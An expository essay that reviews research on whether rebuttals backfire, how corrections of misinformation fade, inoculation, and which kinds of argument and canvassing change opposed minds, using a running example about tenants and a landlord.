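Ditto and Lopez came closer to separating dislike of a conclusion from doubt about it, because they decided who received the bad medical news. But most healthy people would doubt that they had a deficiency they had never heard of. The bad news was therefore surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprising news deserves more checking.

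A better experiment would change people's motives without giving them new information about the issue. One by Toby Bolsen and colleagues (2014) comes close to this design. Participants read about a 2007 American energy law. Some expected to have to justify their choice of political party later, and they agreed with their party about the law more than a comparison group did. That expectation gave them no information about energy, so a difference in prior beliefs can't easily explain the result. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, which should encourage accuracy, but their opinions did not differ from those of the comparison group. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to try to reproduce this and three other experiments on people, but the models' answers did not match the human ones.

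Another of the original studies, from 2013, is harder to interpret. Participants judged the strength of arguments about oil drilling and immigration along party lines, but only when the researchers presented the parties as deeply divided on the issue. Learning of the division may have made participants more loyal to their party. But it may also have given them evidence about the policy, because a person who trusts one party's judgement learns more from its position when the other party strongly disagrees.

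These experiments suggest that motives affect people's opinions, but Ruth can't use them to determine whether a motive is affecting Tom's. His low opinion of her evidence proves little, because someone with no motive could share it. She would learn more by asking how confident he was before he heard the evidence and how confident he is now. The believer in the example thought the study was probably unreliable, but the believer's confidence still fell from 0.90 to 0.61. If Tom finds something wrong with every piece of evidence and his confidence never falls, Ruth has a better reason to suspect that he is protecting the landlord.

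## Whether rebuttals strengthen the views they attack

Ruth may also worry that she is making things worse. If Tom answers each of her points and then says he is surer than ever that the landlord stayed away, she might decide she should have kept quiet. People who choose not to correct false claims in public also say that a correction might only make believers more convinced.

But Tom's remark doesn't show that Ruth strengthened his belief. To know that, she would have to know how sure he would have been if she had said nothing.

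### Four kinds of entrenchment

When people say that someone "dug in", they may mean any of four outcomes. Each takes a different comparison to detect.

| Outcome | What researchers have to compare |
|---|---|
| Belief rises above its level without the rebuttal (the backfire effect) | People who hear the rebuttal and people who don't, divided at random |
| Belief does not move | The same two groups, large enough to rule out a modest fall |
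| Belief falls but later returns | The same two groups, asked again weeks or months later |
| Belief stays the same, but people hold it with more certainty | The same two groups, with a separate question about certainty |

Researchers have not reliably produced the backfire effect, in which a rebuttal strengthens the belief it attacks. Some experiments suggest that people can become more certain of a belief after resisting a rebuttal, and some rebuttals have little measurable effect. The evidence is strongest for a different outcome, in which a rebuttal corrects a belief but the belief later returns.

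To tell whether a rebuttal strengthened a belief, researchers need to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't, as well as asking people before and after. Suppose average belief in a false claim rises from 6.0 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale among people who hear a rebuttal, but from 6.0 to 6.5 among similar people who don't. The rebuttal lowered belief by 0.3 compared with hearing no rebuttal. Belief can rise without any rebuttal because people tend to find a statement more believable the second time they encounter it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

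Researchers need to ask about certainty separately because two people can have the same credence and hold it more or less firmly. Suppose two tenants each think their landlord is 90 percent likely to phone before the next visit. The first has seen the landlord call before nine of ten visits, and the second before 90 of 100. After one visit without a call, the first tenant's estimate should drop to about 82 percent, but the second's should drop only to about 89 percent.

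### Weapons in Iraq

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous with experiments published in 2010. In the first, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read an invented news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the article without this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64 percent of those who read it with the correction. Among non-conservatives, 22 percent agreed without the correction and 13 percent with it.

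There were only 33 conservatives in the two groups together, so the gap amounts to about five people. They were also judging a complicated statement, that Iraq had weapons and an active programme to make them, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed the weapons just before American forces arrived. A student who was sure the weapons had existed, and who had just read that they were missing, had a new reason to agree that somebody hid them. Agreeing with that protective hypothesis is different from becoming more confident that the weapons existed.

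In 2006 the researchers repeated the experiment with simpler wording, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. It had no clear effect on the eight conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire, increasing agreement among conservatives from 36 to 67 percent. Another correction, that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research but had not banned the research, worked on moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. A fifth experiment, on a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore, produced no notable results.

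Two of the five experiments produced backfires, both among conservative students. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains that journalists and other researchers took this to mean that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last, neither of which follows from the experiments.

### Looking for the effect again

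*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested whether corrections strengthen the beliefs they attack, using divisive political issues where this backfire seemed most likely. An early draft covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. According to Poynter (2016), it found only one backfire, on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that result depended on complicated wording. The final version covers five experiments, 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and reports no backfire.

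However, not all the corrections succeeded. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), they significantly improved people's answers on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. On the remaining issues, beliefs may not have changed, or may have changed too little for the experiment to detect.

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the research and found that almost every backfire effect over politics or values had appeared in a subgroup, and that the subgroup varied between studies. In one experiment it was people with the least favourable views of vaccines, in another Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and in a third politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. Attempts to repeat these findings often failed, even with identical materials.

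Chance alone can make a correction seem to backfire in some subgroups. Suppose a correction has no effect on anyone, and a researcher tests it separately in twenty independent subgroups. At the usual standard of significance, each test has a 2.5 percent chance of falsely showing that the correction strengthened the belief, so the chance of at least one such result is about 40 percent. A real effect should appear again in the same subgroup when the study is repeated.

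Swire-Thompson and her co-authors also suspected that the way experiments measured belief could produce apparent backfires. Of the backfires they found, 81 percent came from experiments that measured belief with a single question. Single-question measures showed a backfire 37 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for measures that combined several questions. Answers to a single question are less consistent than combined answers to several, and this inconsistency can look like a change of mind.

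### Moving the wrong way by accident

Average changes in belief can obscure how individuals respond to a rebuttal. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) describes a hypothetical fact-check shown to a hundred people who think the moon landing was fake. Seventy don't change their minds, twenty accept that it happened, and ten become more convinced that it was fake. The average improves, but the fact-check has apparently backfired for ten people. Counting such people directly seems a natural alternative to averaging.

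The count is misleading because people with stable opinions still give different answers at different times. Suppose someone's settled opinion of a claim is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but each time they are asked, they are equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. If a researcher asks twice, there are nine equally likely pairs of answers, and in three of them the second answer is at least two points higher than the first. About a third of such people will therefore seem to have become more convinced, even if they saw no rebuttal.

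Now suppose that everyone reads a correction between the two questions, and it lowers every opinion by exactly one point. The second answer will be 2, 4 or 6. In one of the nine possible pairs, a 3 followed by a 6, the second answer is still at least two points higher than the first. So the correction seems to have backfired for 11 percent of people, even though it lowered everyone's opinion.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured this with real claims. They ran two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, who rated 21 false statements from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction right after the first rating, and the other read none. In the first experiment, belief rose by two points or more in about 13 percent of cases with a correction and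 24 percent without one. In the second, the figures were about 14 and 25 percent. (The article attaches this second pair to the wrong groups at one point, but its own conclusion requires the higher figure to belong to people who read no correction.)

Among people who read corrections, the rate ranged from about 3 percent to 34 percent across statements. It was highest for statements that people rated inconsistently when they saw no correction. This inconsistency accounted for 37 percent of the variation between statements in one experiment and 53 percent in the other. One of the corrections that came closest to backfiring on average addressed the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mainly made of meat, on which few of the American participants probably had a settled view.

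The same experiments tested the idea that people defend the beliefs that matter most to them. Statements that participants considered important were no more likely to backfire than unimportant ones, and statements they believed strongly at the start were, if anything, less likely to. The researchers did not recruit committed conspiracy theorists, so the results are weaker evidence about such people.

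A control group can also show that a rebuttal backfired. If belief rises in 40 percent of people who hear a rebuttal and 25 percent of similar people who don't, then the rebuttal must have raised belief in at least 15 percent of those who heard it. If the two rates are equal, the rebuttal may still have persuaded some people and strengthened belief in a few others, but researchers can't identify those few from the rates.

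### A recent count

In *When Truth Misleads*, Müller and Holzinger (2026) report such a count and conclude that fact-checking often makes beliefs worse. They asked Austrian university students about three claims, then asked again after giving them an ordinary fact-check, a "phase-aware" analysis, or no text. The phase-aware analysis described how the claim fits with the views of several communities.

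| | Average change toward the truth (10-point scale) | Answers that moved away from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact-check | −0.39 | 39.3% |
| Phase-aware analysis | 0.00 | 13.6% |
| No text | −0.14 | 25.9% |

The abstract compares 39.3 percent with 13.6 percent and leaves out the 25.9 percent for students who read nothing. The fact-check added about 13 percentage points to that baseline. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight if all the answers were independent, but they were not, because each student judged several claims. The researchers' own test found no significant difference in average change between the three groups.

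The numbers also don't fit together. The paper reports 158 answers from 45 students about three claims, but 45 students could give only 135.

Only one of the three claims, that 5G phone networks damage health, was false, so this was the fact-check's only rebuttal of a false claim. Students who read it moved a full point toward the truth, compared with about a third of a point for students who read nothing. The fact-check did worst on a true claim about mRNA vaccines and DNA. Students who read it moved 1.42 points away from the truth, compared with 0.20 for those who read nothing. That difference is harder to attribute to chance. The text may have confused the students or made them doubt something they had accepted, and it would be worth testing on more people.

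The paper concludes that fact-checking "reliably harms the sceptical". But in its results, the students who trusted institutions least did not move on average after the fact-check, and those who trusted them most moved furthest from the truth. The least trusting group had only five students, so the experiment can't show much about them either way.

### Repeating a claim in order to deny it

A rebuttal might backfire, even when politics and pride play no part, by introducing people to the claim it denies. If Ruth tells the neighbours that the landlord did not steal anyone's parcels, some will hear the accusation for the first time. A month later, they may connect the landlord with stolen parcels but forget that Ruth denied the theft.

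Psychologists call this the familiarity backfire effect. The usual evidence for it is an unpublished experiment in which people became less favourable to vaccination after reading a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. According to Swire-Thompson and her co-authors, *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found a small effect in its first experiment but not in its later experiments overall. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes a failure to reproduce an earlier backfire effect with vaccine myths, even though the researchers added a version that listed the myths, labelled as myths, without any facts.

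Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested the case of Ruth's neighbours, in which people encounter a correction without having encountered the false claim. Across three experiments with 1,156 people, such corrections did not increase reliance on the false claim either immediately or a week later. The one exception was in the third experiment, where corrections that people had reason to doubt backfired in the answers they wrote in their own words, but not on rating scales.

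That exception makes some sense, since someone who hears an untrustworthy person deny a theft may reasonably wonder why the denial was necessary. But one measure out of two in a single experiment is weak evidence, and the researchers present it as a question for further work. Repeating a false claim seems safe if a clear correction appears next to it. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors still advise against needless repetition and against headlines that state a false claim and leave the correction for the text below, because many people read only the headline.

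### Do corrections of science claims work at all?

A rebuttal that doesn't backfire may still have no effect. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to find this in 2023 when they combined experiments on false claims about science. They wrote in their abstract that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful".

Two versions of their main result are in circulation. Both are expressed as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

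| | Studies | Effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published in 2023 | 74 | 205 | 0.19 | −0.06 to 0.43 |
| After correction | 75 | 245 | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

An early version of a critical comment, *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, quotes the first set of figures, and the published version quotes the second. Simmons (2025) explains in *Meaningless Means #4* that the figures changed because Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in how they had coded some effects and corrected their article. The current figure is 0.11, but many papers still cite the original 0.19. Neither differs significantly from zero.

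The dispute is over what the average measures. In many of these experiments, people read a false claim and then a correction. Suppose their belief in the claim would be 10 out of 100 if they had never read about it, rises to 50 when they read it, and falls to 30 after the correction. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than if they had never read the claim. Chan and Albarracín entered such reductions as positive effects and the remaining increases as negative effects, and averaged them all together. In this example the average would be zero, although the correction removed half of the belief that the claim had added.

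In general, if a false claim raises belief by M and a correction lowers it by c, the average of the two effects is:

(c − (M − c)) / 2 = c − M/2

The result is zero when the correction undoes half the damage, and negative when it undoes less than half. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

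Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and attribute the null result to this pooling. When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect in the corrected data, corrections lowered false belief by 0.48, and an effect of 0.39 remained. Taken at face value, those figures mean that corrections removed a little over half of the effect of the false claims. Simmons warns against citing such averages, because the experiments differ too much for an average to mean much.

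Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling the two kinds of effect. They use "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it. Only 28 percent of the experiments measured both kinds of effect, so pooling let the researchers use more of the data for their main purpose, which was to study what makes corrections work better. They also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave ineffective ones unpublished, and those who study the persistence of false beliefs seem to leave weak persistence unpublished. The pooled data looked more balanced.

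Publication bias is a good reason to suspect that corrections are somewhat weaker than they look. But two opposite biases can cancel out in a graph while both kinds of result remain inaccurate. Chan and Albarracín also write that a negative average would signal a backfire, but under their formula it wouldn't. A correction that removed 40 percent of a false belief would score below zero, even if everyone who read it moved toward the truth.

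The two sides disagree much less about corrections than about the average. Chan and Albarracín estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), which is lower than Simmons's figure because they used a different statistical model. They say they never suggested the effect was zero, but they think corrections work less well for science than in other areas. Butler and colleagues thought that 18 of 52 papers had cited Chan and Albarracín's article as evidence that corrections of science claims don't work, but Chan and Albarracín agreed about only six of these.

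Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and got the same main result, but found a significant effect with some other statistical methods. Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, later co-wrote *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. It concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs but doesn't eliminate them.

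### Beliefs that come back

False beliefs can last a long time even if corrections usually work at least partly. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still said that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan, who helped start this research, now explains this persistence mostly by what happens after a correction.

His clearest example is the rumour that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. After Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, the share of people who said he was born in the country rose immediately. By 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level, although the evidence against the rumour had not weakened. People had forgotten the certificate, or had heard the rumour again from politicians and commentators they trusted.

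Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, fact-checkers examined some articles on websites known for false stories, but only 3 percent of Americans who read one of those articles also read its fact-check. Others accept a corrected fact but keep the opinion they had based on it, or change whom they blame. Tom might admit that the landlord came in and then decide that the landlord must have had a good reason.

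A false belief can survive in a population for years even if corrections almost never strengthen it. Someone whose friend returns to an old opinion months after an argument would do better to repeat the argument than to assume it backfired. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders of a correction make its effect last significantly longer.

### Becoming surer by resisting

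Mill thought that losing an argument can leave a deeply felt opinion more stable than before. Someone who wins an argument, or thinks they have, has a better reason to become surer of their view. The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty tested this in 2002 in experiments with university students. The students read a case for making final-year students pass comprehensive exams, a policy most of them disliked, and had to argue against it. They all read the same arguments, but some believed the arguments were strong and others believed they were weak.

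The students resisted in both cases, and their attitudes to the exams were about the same. But only those who thought they had resisted strong arguments, rather than weak ones, became more certain of their attitudes. This added certainty made their attitudes more resistant to a second attack and a better guide to how they intended to act.

Becoming more confident in a view after hearing it attacked can be reasonable. Suppose Tom has a credence of 0.8 in a view and hears an able critic attack it. If the view is false, the critic has a 60 percent chance of raising an objection Tom can't answer, and if it is true, a 20 percent chance. If Tom answers everything, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, and his credence should rise to 0.89. With a poor critic, the chances might be 10 percent and 5 percent. Answering everything then gives a ratio of only about 1.06, so his credence should barely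 move. On a factual question, a rebuttal that fails this way would produce a small, rational backfire. This reasoning depends on Tom being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and people who know a lot about a subject can always think of something to say, whether or not it is a good answer.

In 2004, Tormala, Petty and their collaborators found that people became more certain of their views after resisting an argument from an expert, but not after resisting one from someone with little expertise. In 2006 they found that people who thought they had resisted with poor counterarguments became less certain, even though their attitudes had not changed. An argument that seems to have failed may therefore have weakened people's confidence in their view. Most of this work comes from one circle of researchers, and other groups have tested it much less than the backfire effect. The results may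 also not apply to religious or political identities, because the experiments tested students' views of an exam policy.

In Müller and Holzinger's newer experiment, average confidence rose by 1.32 points after the fact-check and by only 0.10 without it. This average doesn't show whether the fact-check strengthened the belief that 5G is harmful, because it includes students who already doubted that belief and had good reason to feel more confident after reading that they were right.

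### Inoculation

The idea that a weak attack can strengthen a belief predates both findings. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared beliefs that are never questioned to bodies raised free of germs. Such beliefs may be easy to overturn because their holders have had no practice defending them. McGuire proposed to protect these beliefs as a vaccine does, by exposing people to weakened objections together with answers to them.

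William McGuire studied truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In a 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged about 12.6 among students who met no attack on the truism and about 6.6 among those who read an attack without any preparation. Reading supporting arguments before the attack raised the average only to about 7.4, while working through a few objections and their refutations raised it to about 10.3. A companion experiment found that preparing with refutations also protected students against objections they had not yet seen.

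Other researchers have repeated the basic result many times. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people with no preparation (d = 0.43) and better than people who had read only supporting arguments (d = 0.22).

Inoculation can entrench a belief without making people more confident in it. The effect appears only when a second, better argument arrives, so an experiment that tests a single rebuttal would miss it. If Tom first hears the case against the landlord from a gossip who gets the dates wrong, and Clare explains the mistakes, Ruth's better argument may later have less effect on him than it deserves. The researchers supplied the refutations in these experiments, so the results don't show that every weak argument does this. They are also better evidence about beliefs that people have never had to defend than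 about old disputes in which both sides know the usual objections.

Today researchers mostly use inoculation to teach people to recognize manipulation. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that short training videos had some small adverse effects, including making viewers worse at recognizing when a message was not manipulative. People trained this way may therefore see manipulation in a correct argument too.

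### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous story of entrenchment involves a failed prophecy rather than a rebuttal. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join her group undercover. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reports that no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began calling newspapers and looking for converts.

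Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, his term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy could not easily admit that it was false, so they tried to persuade others, because a belief feels more secure when more people share it. But even in the book, members who had waited for the flood away from the group mostly lost their faith.

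In 2025 Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher of that name) used newly opened archives to re-examine the case in "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'", published in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*. Kelly found that the group had been trying to win converts well before the flood was due, and that it soon stopped doing so and broke up afterwards. He argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The observers also interfered heavily with the group. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the events of the decisive night.

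Martin later led another spiritual group under the name Sister Thedra. A person can give up a prophecy about one date and still keep a wider belief in messages from space, so an outsider could easily describe the same person as having recanted or as having refused to change her mind.

Other failed prophecies give Festinger only partial support. In 1960 about a hundred members of an American Pentecostal group spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported that the members kept their faith and decided that God had been testing them, but did not try to convert anyone. Their belief survived, but showing that it grew stronger would have required measuring their confidence before and after the prophecy failed, and comparing them with similar believers who were still waiting.

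## Arguments that do change opposed minds

*Why Arguments (Almost) Never Work*, a 2024 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, claims that direct arguments against an opponent's view usually fail because they set up a contest that one side has to lose. When a belief is part of people's identity, they defend it as if they were defending themselves. They may, for example, want to avoid embarrassment or keep their place in a church or political group. According to the essay, arguments mostly persuade people who had no opinion to begin with. It makes an exception for facts in which nobody has a personal stake, such as the exact date the Declaration of Independence was signed.

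Part of its evidence is the "boomerang effect", an older name for the backfire effect, which researchers have mostly failed to reproduce. Without that evidence, we are left with the weaker claim that an argument against a belief people care about usually has no effect, which experiments only partly support.

### Misreading the opponent

Some arguments fail because the arguer knows too little about the listener. Ballantyne, in *The Fog of Debate*, compares such arguers to military commanders who can't see the enemy through the smoke. He gives four conditions for a clear view:

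- The arguer knows roughly what the listener thinks.
- The listener understands the argument.
- A listener who understands it would be justified in accepting the conclusion.
- The arguer interprets the listener's reaction correctly.

Arguers often misjudge what their opponents believe. In the early 1990s, psychologists surveyed English professors in California who disagreed about which books students should read. Traditionalists and revisionists both exaggerated their differences and underestimated how much they agreed about the reading list for an introductory course. People also tend to overestimate how extreme their political opponents are, and one experiment found that they underestimate how certain those opponents are. An arguer with both misconceptions will argue against a position the listener doesn't hold and expect the listener to give it up easily.

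The second condition can fail because people usually only sketch an argument and assume the listener can fill in the rest. A listener with different background knowledge may fill in the missing steps incorrectly or think the argument has a gap. The third can fail even when the listener understands the whole argument, because they may have other evidence, such as Tom's ten years of phone calls.

The fourth matters most for judging whether arguments work. Listeners who have no answer may hide their doubts about their own view to save face, and polite listeners may praise an argument they think is hopeless. Everyday experience is therefore poor evidence for the APA essay's claim.

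Arguers also tend to blame the listener. Ballantyne and two psychologists surveyed 600 Americans about the frustration of failing to persuade someone, and described their early findings in Scientific American's *‘Persuasion Fatigue’ Is a Unique Form of Social Frustration*. Ninety-eight percent of participants had felt this frustration. They gave about three times as many reasons involving the other person's failings as their own.

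Ballantyne recommends spending more time preparing to argue, though he doesn't claim to know which methods work. One of his examples is Lycan, who defended Moore against the skeptics. Lycan has always believed the mind is physical, and in the 1980s he used the standard objections to dismiss dualism, the opposing view. In 2006 he taught a seminar in which he played a committed dualist as energetically as he could, and he found those objections much weaker than he had thought.

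### Objections that hide the real one

Even an arguer who listens carefully may not learn someone's real reason for disagreeing. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligent machines because he had no doctorate. He suspected that they had rejected the ideas immediately for sounding like science fiction, and had looked for a reason only when asked for one. He thought that if he had earned a doctorate, they would have told him to come back when he was a famous professor.

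Yudkowsky thinks this happened to Eric Drexler, an early advocate of building machines out of individual molecules. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a doctorate. Drexler spent six years working out the details and earned a doctorate for the work, but Yudkowsky never heard of a critic changing their mind as a result.

That is weak evidence, since critics rarely announce that they have been won over. Asking for a qualification can also be a sincere way of choosing whose arguments to read, which is the second of Dutilh Novaes's three stages. A person may also have several objections, each enough to keep the belief in place. If Ruth answers one of Tom's three objections and he doesn't change his mind, that objection may still have been genuine.

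People's real reason for disagreeing is often hard to put into words or unpleasant to admit. Yudkowsky's list of such reasons includes professional habits of thought, intuitions that come from long experience, and fear of having made a mistake. Tom might say that he doubts Ruth's count of the keys when he is really worried that accusing the landlord could lose them a cheap flat. Before phoning the letting agent, Ruth can ask Tom what he would believe if the agent confirmed her count. Yudkowsky thinks it is fair to ask whether an objection is the real one, but warns that conversations deteriorate quickly when people start to psychoanalyze each other aloud.

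### Problems with a provable answer

Arguments persuade best when the listener can check every step. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. A married Linda would be looking at Patrick, who has no spouse, and an unmarried Linda would have Paul, a married man, looking at her.

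In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave this puzzle to 215 people online. The 166 who gave the usual wrong answer then read one short argument for the right one, which supposedly came from another participant. Sixty-five of them (39 percent) switched, and 62 of those could explain why. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

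These people had started with a definite and opposite opinion. About a third of those with the wrong answer had chosen the highest level of confidence, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about". Confident people were no less likely to switch than the others.

The researchers also checked whether the argument persuaded people merely because it sounded good. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted the now-invalid argument for "yes". In an otherwise identical test where that argument was valid, 21 of 50 people had accepted it.

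Discussion worked better than a single written argument. In another experiment, Swiss students tried the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five, and the share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. In all 11 analysed groups where somebody had solved the puzzle beforehand, the whole group adopted the correct answer. In five of those groups, one person convinced several others who had all agreed on a different answer. The researchers left out one group that rejected a member's correct answer because "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers. Afterwards, 39 percent of the students solved two new versions alone. One version had a different answer, which means many students had learned the reasoning as well as the answer.

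The main obstacle here was that people had not seen a particular step, and discussion let them say where they were stuck. A writer can't rephrase an argument for a reader who misses the point. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but hardly or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues) found in six studies that most people, including specialists, underestimate how much group discussion helps.

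Good arguments did not always persuade people, even on puzzles. When Trouche and colleagues tested ten-year-olds, the right answer prevailed in 14 of 15 groups on two arithmetic problems but in only 8 of 13 on a third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales. On that problem, confident children often persuaded their group to accept a wrong answer. The answers to these puzzles also don't affect anyone's friendships or self-respect, so all of these results fit within the exceptions in the APA essay.

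### Political opponents who read the same article

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people on opposite sides of a political issue read the same argument, they change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. He draws on many experiments in which people were randomly assigned to read an argument or not.

In one, the treatment group read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. The comparison group read no article. Both then rated a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment on 860 people from an online labour market and on 518 policy professionals, such as journalists and political staff. The article raised support by these amounts:

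| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

All four groups moved towards the senator's position, although the change among Democratic professionals was small enough to be due to chance. Ten days later, the online Republicans had kept 80 percent of the change, the online Democrats 58 percent, and the professionals less than half.

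The shifts were only loosely parallel, since the online Republicans moved twice as far as the Democrats. The article therefore widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points, even though it persuaded people in both. Coppock accepts that the size of the effect sometimes differs between groups, but he considers it more important that groups don't move in opposite directions. None of the experiments in his book found that they did.

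A typical effect in these experiments is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and by the tenth day it shrinks to between a third and a half of its original size. Some articles have larger effects. According to one of Coppock's co-authors, writing in The Washington Post, an article about veterans raised agreement with its proposal by 28 percentage points, and the effect was still 14 points a month later.

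These articles probably persuaded readers by giving them information they lacked, since few would already have known the case for each proposal. Coppock's claim doesn't cover messages about which party or group supports a policy. Such messages often push the two sides apart, and many real political arguments contain them.

A 2019 draft of the book has an imaginary example of how they can mix. An uncle at Thanksgiving dinner argues for a wall on the Mexican border, and his progressive niece or nephew is furious. On scales from 1 to 100, Coppock supposes that the conversation lowers their support for the wall from 2 to 1, because they now associate it with people like the uncle. But it raises their support for other border security from 20 to 25, because some of what he said about threats made sense. Their liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8, so he would certainly think he had persuaded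 nobody.

A small shift in opinion rarely makes anyone change sides. Suppose the opinions of a hostile group follow a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation below the point at which people begin to support a policy. About 16 percent of the group then support it. If an argument moves everyone a tenth of a standard deviation toward support, that rises to about 18 percent. Two or three people in a hundred have changed sides, and the rest are slightly more favorable. Campaigners with a million readers might be delighted with that, but someone arguing with one relative would almost certainly not see the relative change sides.

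### Stories on the doorstep

Some campaigners have tried to reduce voters' defensiveness through deep canvassing, in which a canvasser knocks on a door, asks for the voter's opinion on an issue and listens without criticizing it. The two then exchange stories from their own lives. In an early experiment in Florida about prejudice against transgender people, canvassers asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different. *Durably reducing transphobia* reports that one conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months.

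*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments on which part of these conversations mattered. Across them, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. In the first experiment, about unauthorized immigrants, some voters heard only arguments, and others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the conversations with stories made attitudes more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, about transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04, the smaller one when canvassers telephoned.

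This is the best evidence for the APA essay's view, because the arguments failed and a gentler approach succeeded. Kalla and Broockman think people resist persuasion partly because giving way would mean admitting a mistake or feeling manipulated. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, a listener can easily reply that they still compete for jobs. A story is harder to argue with, and a canvasser who doesn't judge makes reconsidering less embarrassing. The obstacle would then be the embarrassment of conceding to someone. But the canvassers added the stories and the non-judgmental listening together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

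The effect of 0.08 is no larger than that of a typical newspaper article in Coppock's experiments. Its advantage is that it lasted for months. But deep canvassing does not always work. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that Broockman and Kalla found no effect in an experiment about abortion. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which canvassing raised support for reducing the number of people in jail. The increase lasted at least a week but had largely faded six months later.

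### Answering the believer's own evidence

Even belief in conspiracy theories can be reduced slightly, although believers can treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, combined the results of experiments that tried to reduce such beliefs and had a comparison group, covering 56 samples and 27,996 people. On average, the interventions reduced belief by 0.16 standard deviations. Stasielowicz compares this to dimming a light instead of switching it off (Dolan, 2026, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*).

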